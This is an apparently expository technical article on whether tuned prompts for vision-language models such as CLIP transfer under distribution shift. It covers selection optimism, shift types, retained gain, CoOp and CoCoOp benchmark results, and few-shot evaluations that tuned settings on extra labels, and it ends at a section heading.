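# Distribution shift in prompt-optimised vision-language models: testing whether a tuned prompt transfers to new data

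## What a tuned prompt is and what it means for it to transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together as input. It can answer a question about a chest X-ray, such as "Is there fluid around the lungs?", or pick the species of a bird in a photograph from a list. There are two ways to improve its results on a particular task. One is to retrain the model, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. The other, which takes less computation, is to leave the weights alone and change the prompt, the text given to the model with the image.

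A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes prompts, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the best. The prompt in use before the search is the seed prompt, and the one the search returns is the tuned prompt. The tuned prompt usually scores higher, but the gain may shrink or vanish on images from another hospital, another camera or a later year. Some of the gain may never have been real, because the search picked a prompt that happened to suit the examples it was scored on. Some may have been real but specific to the kind of data used in the search. More labelled examples help with the first problem but do little for the second, so it is useful to measure the two separately.

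### How a prompt acts on the model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of a dual-encoder model. It has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training on captioned images from the web pushed the embeddings of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short description of every candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text network embeds each description, the image network embeds the photograph, and the program computes the cosine similarity s_c between the image and each class c. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

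p(c | x) = exp(s_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / τ)

Here x is the image, the sum runs over all the classes k, and τ is the temperature, a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities are concentrated on the closest match. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

The wording around the class name affects accuracy. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compared bare class names with the template "A photo of a {label}." The template added 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and combining 80 templates added another 3.5. Part of the reason is that a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and in a dataset of pets "boxer" means a dog, but the word alone doesn't give the text network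 that context.

A prompt search on CLIP changes what surrounds the class name. The result may be a written prompt or a set of learned prompt vectors, which are trained numbers that take the place of words. Either kind changes the class embeddings and leaves the image embeddings fixed, so the search moves the borders between classes to fit the images it used. If images from a new camera fall in a different part of the embedding space, those borders may no longer separate the classes well.

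A generative VLM reads an image and an instruction and writes its answer. The Qwen3-VL models, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, have three parts. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, a small network compresses each two-by-two block of features into one "visual token", and a language model reads the visual tokens along with the text. The language model then produces the answer piece by piece. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on VLMs, writes the probability of an answer t_1, …, t_n given the visual tokens v as

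p(t_1, …, t_n | v) = Π_i p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}, v)

Every factor depends on the instruction, so changing its wording can affect every word of the answer. The instruction can direct the model to a part of the image, define a term, or set the format of the answer.

Many benchmarks count an answer as right only if it matches the reference text, so a prompt can raise the score by making the model write "yes" where it used to write a sentence. That gain would disappear under a scoring rule that accepts both forms. Other tuned prompts contain advice about the images. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that inspects the images on which the model failed. Its prompts included instructions to verify the anatomical level of a CT slice, or to read a chart's axes and units before comparing values. On the paper's benchmarks, the mean accuracy of one small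 model, Qwen3.5-4B, ranged from 70.3% to 75.0% across competitive prompts.

### The search and the data it uses

Liu and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem. Given N examples, each with an image x_i, a question q_i and a correct answer y_i, find the prompt

p* = argmax_p (1/N) Σ_i 1[M(p, x_i, q_i) = y_i]

where M is the model with its weights fixed and 1[·] equals one when the answer is right and zero otherwise. In plain words: find the prompt under which the model gets the largest share of the examples right. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so optimisers work in rounds. A typical loop, from *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), runs the current prompt on a training set, collects the wrong answers, and gives the prompt and the failures to a language model with a request for revised versions. It scores those versions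 on a separate validation set and keeps the highest scorer. After at most three iterations the chosen prompt meets a third set of examples, the test set, for the first and only time.

The optimiser learns from mistakes on the training set and uses the validation set to choose the best prompt. The test set is for estimating how good that prompt is, and the estimate is reliable only if the test set was not used in the search. Otherwise, the score can be inflated. In a diagnostic run on a text task in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), the optimiser reached 95.3% when it received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not.

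Validation scores need correcting even though the model's weights never change and so cannot memorise anything. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) attributes the bias to choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same examples. Equally good prompts will still score slightly differently on a finite set of examples, because each set happens to favour some prompts over others. The prompt with the highest score therefore tends to be one that the sample favoured. The same bias would arise with questionnaires. The guide recommends exploring freely on 10–20% of the labelled data, choosing among a frozen list of prompts on 40–60%, and reporting the result on the remaining 20–30%, which must not have been used before.

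The effect is easy to find in practice. Across 17 runs in which Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser returned an edited prompt, the average gain over the seed was 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples. Three of the 12 prompts that improved on validation did worse than the seed on the test. The runs used text tasks with small validation sets, and in one a 12-point gain amounted to three examples out of 25. One benchmark took its test problems from a later year's mathematics problems, so that difference may explain a little of the gap.

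Deployment data, the fourth kind, are the images and questions the prompt is applied to in use. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that these data come without correct answers. A clean test set is not a substitute, because it usually comes from the same source as the training and validation sets, called the development distribution. The score on the test set holds for that source but may not hold for the deployment distribution.

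### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the development and deployment distributions. If x is the input and y the correct answer, the probability of a pair factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and shifts are usually named according to which factor has changed. The definitions below follow *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026).

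In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, so a given input still has the same correct answer. Castro and colleagues describe a model developed on brain scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine and then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. A prompt tuned on the 3-tesla scans can lose accuracy on the clinical ones if it relies on a detail that the weaker scanner blurs.

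In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. For example, a much smaller share of patients are sick at a screening clinic than on a specialist ward, though the disease looks the same in both. Label shift can reverse a prompt's advantage even if the model treats each image the same way as before. Suppose the model detects 60% of diseased scans and clears 90% of healthy ones with the seed prompt. The tuned prompt makes it more likely to report disease, so it detects 85% and clears 75%. Switching to the tuned prompt then raises accuracy from 75% to 80% if half the patients are ill, but lowers it from 87% to 76% if one in ten is ill.

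Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same image now has a different correct answer. Two hospitals may grade the same lesion on different scales, or a new guideline may move the threshold for a diagnosis. When the prompt is written text, a search may well put the first hospital's grading rules into it. A vaguer seed prompt could then lose less accuracy at the second hospital than the tuned one. But a person can read the outdated rule and correct it, which is hardly possible with learned prompt vectors.

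These categories are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. Abdelsamea and colleagues list scanner differences under both covariate shift and a fourth type, conditional shift, in which p(x | y) changes. A model may also start to flag more scans as diseased either because disease has become more common or because the scans come from a new machine, and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that the two can change the model's outputs in similar ways. The distinction matters because recalibrating the outputs for a new disease rate assumes that nothing else has changed.

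Three more changes come up often with VLMs, and one is new classes. A user of CLIP can add a class by typing its name, so a prompt tuned on some classes may be used on others. CoOp, the best-known method for learned prompt vectors, averages 82.69% accuracy on the classes it trained on and 63.22% on new ones across 11 datasets, according to *CAPT* (2026). Some of that gap may arise only because the new classes are harder.

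Subgroup shares can also change. Overall accuracy is a weighted average, Σ_g w_g A_g, where w_g is the share of group g in the data and A_g is the accuracy on that group. If the development data contain mostly older patients and the clinic sees mostly younger ones, overall accuracy can change even if accuracy within each group does not. A prompt that raises accuracy on the larger group but lowers it on the smaller one can improve overall accuracy on the development data, then reduce it when the group shares are reversed.

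For a generative VLM, the input x also includes the question, so new wording is a shift even when the images are identical. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) brings together ten visual question-answering datasets to separate such cases. One has three rephrasings of each question, another has images with irrelevant objects removed, and others have both new images and new questions.

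### From a drop in accuracy to a retained gain

Three accuracies describe the fate of a prompt. A_V is its accuracy on the validation set, A_D its true accuracy on the development distribution, and A_T its true accuracy on the deployment distribution. The first is a score anyone can read off. The other two are averages over endless supplies of data, and in practice a sample of fresh labelled examples from each source has to estimate them. The whole drop splits in two:

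A_V − A_T = (A_V − A_D) + (A_D − A_T)

The first bracket is selection optimism, the amount by which the validation score flatters the chosen prompt. The second is the loss to shift.

This split comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), who rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks by closely repeating the original collection procedure. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. They divided the drop into an "adaptivity gap", a "distribution gap" and random sampling error. Because the first two can't be told apart using a single model, they compared many. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better ones kept or widened their lead, which would be unexpected if the high scores had come from years of tuning to the old test set. They attributed most of the drop to the new images being slightly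 harder. Someone tuning a prompt doesn't have to rely on this kind of inference, because they can estimate A_D directly from labelled development examples set aside before the search begins.

Neither bracket yet shows whether the tuning was worth it. For that the seed prompt has to go through the same measurements. Retained gain is the tuned prompt's gain over the seed on deployment data, divided by its gain on fresh development data:

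retained gain = (A_T of tuned − A_T of seed) / (A_D of tuned − A_D of seed)

A ratio of 1 means that the whole gain carried over to deployment, and 0 means that none of it did. A negative ratio means that the tuned prompt is better than the seed prompt on development data but worse in deployment. The ratio is not useful when the gain on development data is close to zero.

An invented example shows how the pieces fit. All figures are percentages.

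| Prompt | Validation set (A_V) | Development distribution (A_D) | Deployment distribution (A_T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Tuned | 80 | 76 | 61 |
| Gain over seed | 10 | 6 | 1 |

The tuned prompt's score falls 19 points, from 80 to 61. Selection optimism accounts for 4 of these points (80 − 76) and shift for the other 15 (76 − 61). The seed prompt's score has no selection optimism, because no search picked the prompt for its score on these examples, but it also falls 10 points under shift. The deployment data are harder for this model under either prompt. The remaining 5 points of the tuned prompt's 15-point shift loss are specific to that prompt, and they reduce its gain over the seed from 6 points to 1. The retained gain is 1/6, or about 17%.

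The tuned prompt's 19-point drop is not enough to choose between the two prompts, because the choice also depends on the seed's score in deployment. With the same drop, the tuned prompt would be 11 points ahead and the search a clear success if the seed had scored 50, but going back to the seed would be sensible if it had scored 65.

Real data show the same thing. Huang and colleagues took PaliGemma-3B, a generative VLM, and trained it on a general question-answering dataset called VQAv2. They adjusted weights, not prompts, but the arithmetic carries over. The trained model scored 86.29 on VQAv2 and only 42.08 on TextVQA, where the questions require reading text in the image. That looks like a collapse. The untrained model, however, had scored 54.42 and 14.86, so a gain of about 32 points at home was still a gain of 27 on the new data, and the retained gain is 0.85. On VizWiz, a set of often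 poor photographs that users took themselves, the trained model scored 22.92 against 16.84 before training. There the retained gain is only 0.19. (The VQAv2 examples also served for model selection, though with more than 200,000 of them the optimism should be slight.)

Both prompts should be tested on the same new examples. If each had its own sample, one might get easier images, and the difference between the samples would look like a difference between the prompts. On shared examples, items that both prompts get right or both get wrong cancel out. The difference in accuracy then depends only on recoveries, which the seed prompt gets wrong and the tuned prompt gets right, and regressions, which the seed prompt gets right and the tuned prompt gets wrong. One of Mitra and Mahmud's comparisons, on 393 multiple-choice questions, had 31 recoveries and 23 regressions, a net gain of 8 questions,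 or 2 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is about 1.9 points, so even the paired comparison leaves it in doubt. With two separate samples of the same size, the standard error would have been about 3 points. If answers changed at the same rate in the invented example, it would take more than 5,000 labelled deployment examples to distinguish its remaining one-point gain from zero.

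## CoOp: learned prompt vectors tested on new classes and new image styles

CoOp, short for Context Optimization, tunes a prompt for CLIP by training the vectors placed before the class name. Researchers have tested CoOp and its successors on the same public datasets since 2021, so there is a long record of how these prompts transfer. When the image style changes but the classes stay the same, CoOp keeps a little under half of its gain. On classes not seen in training, it does worse than a hand-written prompt.

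### How CoOp and CoCoOp work

CLIP's text network first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of 512 numbers. In "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", the vectors before the animal's name are identical. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaced these shared vectors with trainable ones. The prompt for class i becomes

t_i = [v_1, v_2, …, v_M, c_i]

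where c_i is the usual vector for the class name and v_1 to v_M are the learned prompt vectors. M is typically 4 or 16. With four vectors there are only 2,048 numbers to train.

During training, the program classifies each labelled image x with CLIP, using the trainable vectors in the prompt of every class. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), which is low when the correct class y gets a high probability. The program calculates how a small change in each number in these vectors would affect the loss, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. This calculation runs back through the text network, but the weights of both networks stay frozen.

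CoOp needs little data. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 1 to 16 labelled images per class for up to 200 epochs (passes through the images). With 16 images per class, CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network gained about 15 points on average over hand-written prompts across 11 datasets. The gain was more than 45 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. On Food101, where some training labels are wrong, CoOp did worse than the hand-written prompt.

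The learned vectors don't form readable text. When Zhou and colleagues looked up the dictionary word closest to each vector, they found "fluffy" and "paw" in the prompt for a dataset of pets, but the full sequences made no sense. They also warned that a vector need not mean the same as its nearest word. Finding traces of the development data in a prompt therefore requires testing it on other data.

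About six months later the same group proposed a variant, CoCoOp, whose prompt depends on the image. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, added a small network h that takes the image's embedding x and produces one extra vector, π = h(x). CoCoOp adds π to each of the trained vectors:

v_m(x) = v_m + π

They reasoned that fixed vectors specialise in the training classes, while a prompt that describes the individual image should be less tied to them. CoCoOp is slower, because CLIP has to process the prompts of all classes again for every image. The group trained it on one image at a time, for 10 epochs.

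### Three tests of transfer

The CoCoOp paper set out three tests that most later work has repeated. Each test uses 16 training images per class and a larger image network, ViT-B/16, and averages the results over three runs.

The base-to-new test covers 11 datasets, from everyday objects to car models, textures and satellite photographs. It splits each dataset's classes into two equal halves, "base" and "new". It trains the prompt on the base classes, then measures accuracy separately on fresh images of the base classes and on images of the new classes. In each measurement, the model chooses only among the classes in that half.

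The cross-dataset test changes both the images and the classes. The program trains one prompt on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then applies it to the other ten datasets, filling in their class names.

The domain generalisation test also trains on ImageNet, but tests on four variants that keep its class names. ImageNetV2 is the test set rebuilt by Recht and colleagues. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the same 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A covers 200 of the classes with photographs chosen because they fooled earlier classifiers, and ImageNet-R shows 200 classes as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and similar forms.

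### New classes

These are the base-to-new results, in percent, averaged over the 11 datasets:

| Measure | Hand-written (CLIP) | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes | 69.34 | 82.69 | 80.47 |
| New classes | 74.22 | 63.22 | 71.69 |
| Harmonic mean | 71.70 | 71.66 | 75.83 |

CoOp scores 19 points lower on the new classes than on the base classes. This can't be because the new classes are harder, since the hand-written prompt scores about 5 points higher on them than on the base classes. Compared with that prompt, CoOp gains 13.35 points on base classes and loses 11.00 on new ones, so its retained gain (the new-class change divided by the base-class gain) is −0.82. It scores lower than the hand-written prompt on the new classes of all 11 datasets. The loss is 0.26 points on ImageNet, but it reaches 18.72 on the texture dataset and 21.45 on UCF101, where the task is to recognise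 an action from a video frame.

The base-class scores come from images that CoOp did not train on, so the prompt has improved recognition of the base classes rather than just memorising its 16 examples per class. But the cross-entropy loss compares the base classes only with one another. The learned vectors can therefore shift the embeddings of other class names in ways that hurt classification without raising the training loss, and the harm appears only when a user enters those names.

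The harmonic mean, 2BN/(B + N) for base accuracy B and new accuracy N, is a common summary of this test. CoOp scores 71.66 and the hand-written prompts 71.70, so the mean is little help in choosing between them. CoOp is much the better choice for someone who will use only the base classes, but the worse choice for someone who will use only new ones. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that had to choose among base and new classes together. CoCoOp averaged 69.13% and CoOp 65.55%, only 0.33 points above the 65.22% of the hand-written prompts.

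CoCoOp loses much less than CoOp on new classes, with a retained gain of −0.23, but it still trails the hand-written prompt on 7 of the 11 datasets. Zhou and colleagues tested whether its advantage came from having more trainable parameters. When they gave CoOp 60 vectors, making it almost as large as CoCoOp, its accuracy on new ImageNet classes fell from 67.88% to 65.34%, compared with 70.43% for CoCoOp.

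### New image styles

CoOp does better when the class names stay the same. The accuracies below are from the CoCoOp paper. The retained gain is calculated with the hand-written prompt as the seed and ImageNet as the development data.

| Test set | Hand-written | CoOp | CoCoOp | Retained, CoOp | Retained, CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73 | 71.51 | 71.02 | | |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.83 | 64.20 | 64.07 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
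| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.15 | 47.99 | 48.75 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.77 | 49.71 | 50.63 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.96 | 75.21 | 76.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Average of the four | 57.18 | 59.28 | 59.91 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

CoOp improves on the hand-written prompt by 4.78 points on ImageNet and by an average of 2.10 points on the four ImageNet variants, so it keeps about 44% of its gain. It keeps the most on ImageNetV2, the variant closest to the original, and the least on the artworks of ImageNet-R. It still beats the hand-written prompt on all four variants, whereas on new classes it did worse than that prompt on every dataset.

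The 44% figure applies only to a short prompt. The CoOp paper reported the same test for four image networks and two prompt lengths. With four vectors, the retained gain on the four-variant average works out at between 33% and 44%. With 16 vectors, it is between 13% and 24%, and on three of the four networks the longer prompt is less accurate than the hand-written one on ImageNet-R. This difference can't be predicted from accuracy on ImageNet, where the two lengths are less than a point apart. Zhou and colleagues suggested that shorter prompts overfit less because they have fewer numbers to train. On new classes, however, longer prompts did better in the CoCoOp paper's comparison of lengths.

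The amount of training data also matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained CoOp with 16 vectors on four images per class, using ResNet-50. CoOp gained 1.56 points on ImageNet but lost 0.65 points on average across the four variants.

Changing the labels can have the same effect even if the images stay the same. In *Any-Shift Prompting for Generalization over Distributions*, Xiao, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested prompts trained on ImageNet by having the model classify the ImageNet validation images into broader categories. The hand-written prompt scored 69.23% and CoOp 69.35%. CoOp's lead shrank from almost five points on the original classes to 0.12 points, which suggests that much of what it learned was how to distinguish those classes from one another.

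In the cross-dataset test, CoOp averages 63.88% on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, and CoCoOp averages 65.74%. Zhou and colleagues compared only learned prompts here, but the average for hand-written prompts can be estimated from the test with base and new classes combined. Hand-written prompts averaged 65.22% over 11 datasets in that test, and removing ImageNet, at 66.73%, leaves about 65.1% for the other ten. By this estimate, CoOp's ImageNet prompt is about 1.2 points worse than the hand-written prompts, and CoCoOp's is about 0.7 points better. This comparison is demanding for the learned prompts because each dataset has its own hand-written prompt, while CoOp and CoCoOp each use a single prompt learned on ImageNet for all ten.

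### Why longer training hurts new classes

Ma and colleagues tracked CoOp's accuracy over 50 epochs of training on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. Accuracy on base classes rose for about 10 epochs and then declined, while accuracy on new classes fell throughout.

To find out why, they saved the prompt vectors after every epoch and used principal component analysis to extract the main direction in which the vectors moved during epochs 1–10 and during epochs 31–50. On four datasets the early and late directions were nearly perpendicular, with inner products between −0.01 and −0.06. They took this as a sign that CoOp learns different things early and late in training. This evidence is weak on its own, because sixteen vectors of 512 numbers form a space of 8,192 dimensions, where two directions picked at random are also nearly perpendicular.

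In a second, more convincing experiment, Ma and colleagues retrained CoOp twice from the same starting point, using one image per class. One run could move the vectors only along the early directions, and the other only along the late ones. Accuracy on base-class test images rose and stayed high in the first run, but in the second it rose and then fell, much as in the original training. They concluded that CoOp first learns features that hold generally and later learns spurious ones that happen to separate the training images.

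Limiting all of training to the early directions also helped with new classes. Over the 11 datasets, with four training images per class, CoOp averaged 58.75% on new classes, the restricted version 62.30% and the hand-written prompt 69.05%. The restriction recovered about a third of the loss, so the rest must have another source. Adding a penalty when the text embeddings of new class names drifted away from those that hand-written prompts produce raised the average to 66.91%. This test supplied the names of the new classes during training, which is realistic only if a user knows in advance which classes will be added.

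Early stopping is hard to apply as a remedy. Zang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization*, plotted CoOp's accuracy over 200 epochs and found it difficult to pick a point with good results on both base and new classes. By the time the prompt reached its best accuracy on base classes, its accuracy on new classes had dropped. A validation set of base-class images would favour this later point. Choosing an earlier point based on evidence would require labelled images of the new classes, and a user who had those could train on them.

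Training length also complicates the comparison between CoOp and CoCoOp. CoOp trains for 200 epochs by default and CoCoOp for 10, as Zang and colleagues point out. Part of CoCoOp's 8.47-point lead on new classes may therefore come from shorter training rather than from its image-dependent prompt. When Ma and colleagues followed CoOp's training schedule, CoCoOp led by only 1.67 points, which is consistent with this explanation. But they also used a smaller image network and fewer training images, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

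### What the later methods changed

Several successors change CoOp's training to account for classes outside the base half. OGEN, by Zang and colleagues, generates artificial examples of such classes. For an unfamiliar class such as "raccoon", it finds the three known classes whose names are most similar according to CLIP's text network, perhaps including "cat" and "bear". A small network then combines image embeddings from those classes into an artificial embedding of a raccoon. CoOp trains on the real and artificial examples together, which also discourages overconfident predictions on unfamiliar classes. Its average accuracy on new classes rises from 63.22% to 69.54%, and its average on base classes also rises slightly. OGEN helped less with methods that train for only a few epochs, which had less overfitting to correct.

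Another approach leaves the prompt and the data alone and changes only the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for vectors v that solve

min_v max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(v + ε)

where L is the training loss and ε is any small change to the vectors, no larger than ρ. In other words, it prefers a prompt whose loss stays low even after the worst small nudge. The idea is that a prompt which works only at one precise setting has probably fitted accidents of the training images. Rajoli, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *SAMPLe*, applied the standard form of this to CoOp, and its new-class average rose from 63.22% to 73.28%. Their own refinement brought it to 76.76%, with 81.52% on base classes.

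With a different optimiser, CoOp's fixed vectors do better on new classes than both CoCoOp and the hand-written prompts. This is strong evidence against Zhou and colleagues' original explanation for CoOp's failure, which was that it uses the same vectors for every image.

Progress on the ImageNet variants has been much slower. The table below shows results for both tests. *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, 2026) provides the figures for MaPLe, PromptSRC, MMLoP and MPCLe, four other prompt-learning methods that it compares with its own.

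| Prompt | Year | New classes | ImageNet | Four-variant average | Retained gain on variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (CLIP) | 2021 | 74.22 | 66.73 | 57.18 | |
| CoOp | 2021 | 63.22 | 71.51 | 59.28 | 0.44 |
| CoCoOp | 2022 | 71.69 | 71.02 | 59.91 | 0.64 |
| MaPLe | 2023 | 75.14 | 70.72 | 60.28 | 0.78 |
| PromptSRC | 2023 | 76.10 | 71.27 | 60.65 | 0.76 |
| MMLoP | 2026 | 75.98 | 71.00 | 60.46 | 0.77 |
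| MPCLe | 2026 | 76.61 | 71.33 | 60.86 | 0.80 |
| ProCAP | 2026 | 77.61 | 72.14 | 60.58 | 0.63 |
| CoOp with SAMPLe | 2026 | 76.76 | 70.60 | 60.51 | 0.86 |
| TCP with SAMPLe | 2026 | 77.05 | 71.17 | 61.90 | 1.06 |

New-class accuracy has risen by about 14 points since CoOp. Eleven of those points only recover the accuracy that CoOp lost relative to hand-written prompts, and the best method in the table is 3.4 points ahead of those prompts. On the four ImageNet variants, PromptSRC had reached an average of 60.65% by 2023. The 2026 methods that Abbas and colleagues list, and their own method, average between 60.46% and 60.86%. These differences mean little, because the standard error of each average is about 0.2 points given the sizes of the test sets, although comparing methods on the same images reduces the uncertainty somewhat. ProCAP has the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table, but its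 extra gain there didn't carry over to the variants.

The last row shows the clearest improvement, where Rajoli and colleagues combined their optimiser with TCP, a method that adapts the prompt to each class. The combination reached 61.90% and kept its entire ImageNet gain, but that score is only 1.25 points above the best result of 2023.

Larger gains on the variants have come from changing the prompt after deployment. The method of Xiao and colleagues generates a new prompt for each test image from a prompt learned in training, the image's embedding and the embeddings of all the class names. It learns to do this by treating each new batch of training images as if it came from a different distribution than the earlier batches. Its average accuracy on the variants is 60.85%, about the same as that of the methods above. Xiao and colleagues also report results for test-time prompt tuning, which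 optimises the prompt on each test image without using its label. Adding it to CoOp raised the average from 59.28% to 62.84%, and adding it to their own method brought the average to 63.80%. For CoOp, most of the increase came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 49.71% to 57.95%. Test-time tuning requires a round of optimisation for every image, and it leaves no single tuned prompt that could be tested once and then used.

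### Is the hand-written prompt a fair baseline?

Zhou and colleagues note that people had intensively tuned the hand-written prompts in the CLIP rows for each dataset, using all the classes in the test data. For satellite images, the prompt is "a centered satellite photo of [CLASS]." Even small changes can matter, since adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech101 by more than 5 points. In the base-to-new test, the people who wrote the CLIP prompts had therefore seen the new classes, while CoOp was trained without them. This advantage may account for some of CoOp's 11-point loss.

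The CoOp paper lists the generic prompt "a photo of a [CLASS]." for four of the 11 datasets and a prompt adapted to the subject for each of the other seven. On new classes, CoOp scores an average of 7.1 points below the generic prompt and 13.2 below the adapted ones. This fits the idea that human tuning of the prompts widens the gap, although the two groups of datasets also differ in subject matter. Human tuning can't be the whole explanation, because even the generic prompt beats CoOp by 14.5 points on new car models.

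On ImageNet the bias is in the opposite direction, because hand-written prompts can do better than a single generic one. Zhou and colleagues also compared CoOp with an ensemble of hand-written prompts tuned on ImageNet. With the ViT-B/16 network, the single prompt scored 66.73%, the ensemble 68.74% and a 16-vector CoOp prompt 71.92%. CoOp's gain is 3.2 points over the ensemble, compared with 5.2 over the single prompt. A retained gain calculated against the ensemble could be higher or lower than 0.44, depending on how well the ensemble does on the four variants.

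The later methods also benefit from their designers having worked with the same 11 datasets and four ImageNet variants for years. This advantage is separate from the undisclosed validation labels in some few-shot studies and the possible overlap between the test images and CLIP's pretraining data. Each new method had to score well on those test sets to be worth publishing, so selection has probably inflated the published averages somewhat, even if no one chose a prompt using the test images. A new dataset would remove this advantage from both learned and hand-written prompts, provided that whoever writes the hand-written prompt does so before seeing any scores.

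## Few-shot CLIP benchmarks that used more labels than they reported

Few-shot methods such as CoOp and its competitors train on only 1 to 16 labelled images, or "shots", per class. They also have settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate or the weight of CLIP's original prediction. In many published studies, researchers chose these settings using labels beyond the reported shots. For example, the satellite dataset EuroSAT has ten classes, so a 16-shot training set contains 160 images, but the dataset's usual split also includes 5,400 labelled validation images.

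If researchers choose the settings on the test images, the score is biased upward because they picked the settings that did best on those same images. If they use a separate validation set, the score is a fair estimate for someone who has a similar set, but too high for someone who has only the few-shot training examples.

### Published methods without a validation set

Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, mainly studied adapters, which leave the prompt alone and correct CLIP's output with a small added component. One of them, Tip-Adapter, scores each class c as

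score_c = α a_c + s_c / τ

where s_c is the usual similarity between the image and the class description, a_c measures how similar the image is to the training images of class c, and α sets the balance. Tip-Adapter's public code searched for the best α on the test images for ImageNet and on large validation sets for the other datasets. Even the search range depended on the dataset, running from 1.17 to 7 for ImageNet and from 10 to 50 for Flowers102. CLIP-Adapter, which modifies the image embedding, has a similar weight. Its developers wrote that they tried several values on each dataset and reported the best result. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues could reproduce their scores only by searching on the test images.

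To see how much this mattered, they tuned the settings on one dataset and applied them to another. In the worst case, accuracy fell 21% below that of a linear probe, a much simpler method that keeps the image embeddings fixed and trains one vector per class. Their linear probe starts each vector at the text embedding of the hand-written prompt for that class, so before training it makes the same predictions as CLIP.

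They then ran a validation-free evaluation, in which each method sees only the shots and uses the same settings on all 11 datasets. They included a method of their own, CLAP, which adds a penalty λ_c‖w_c − t_c‖² to the linear probe's loss. This discourages the vector w_c from moving away from the text embedding t_c. The weight λ_c is the average probability that CLIP gives to the correct class on the shots of class c, so the vectors move less for classes that CLIP already recognises. These are the average accuracies with a ResNet-50 image network, in percent:

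| Method | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 57.71 | 57.71 | 57.71 |
| Tip-Adapter | 58.86 | 61.49 | 64.61 |
| Tip-Adapter, trained version | 60.29 | 65.32 | 71.40 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 58.43 | 66.18 | 73.35 |
| Linear probe | 61.28 | 67.98 | 74.37 |
| CLAP | 62.79 | 69.13 | 74.57 |

The linear probe beats both adapters at every shot count in the table. But Tip-Adapter's result depends partly on the fixed value of α. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues set it to 1, the starting point that Tip-Adapter's developers recommend, and another value might have done better. CLAP's design also benefited from labelled data. On the same benchmark, setting its penalty weights once gave a 4-shot average of 69.13%, compared with 63.83% when they were updated throughout training. "Validation-free" therefore means that nobody tuned the method separately for each dataset, though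 extra labels could still have influenced it.

The evidence against CoOp is weaker. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues copied its scores from earlier papers, so their experiment doesn't show how it performs without a validation set. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) includes CoOp results from an evaluation that allowed only a small validation set. CoOp averaged 67.23% with 4 shots and 74.06% with 16, slightly above the copied scores of 66.47% and 73.33%. The two evaluations differ in other ways, but I see no sign in these results that CoOp needs thousands of validation images to reach its published accuracy.

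Fixed settings also caused problems under distribution shift. With the larger ViT-B/16 network, an enhanced version of TaskRes, another adapter, gained 2.13 points over the hand-written prompts on ImageNet but lost 1.82 on the four variants. CLAP gained 4.67 points on ImageNet and 2.87 on the variants, a retained gain of 0.61. That figure may be too high because the two hand-written baselines may come from different prompts. The ImageNet baseline, 68.71%, is close to the prompt ensemble's score in the CoOp paper, while the baseline on the variants, 57.17%, is almost exactly the score of a single prompt. This difference would have given CLAP an easier comparison on the variants than on ImageNet.

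### A mixing weight chosen on the test images

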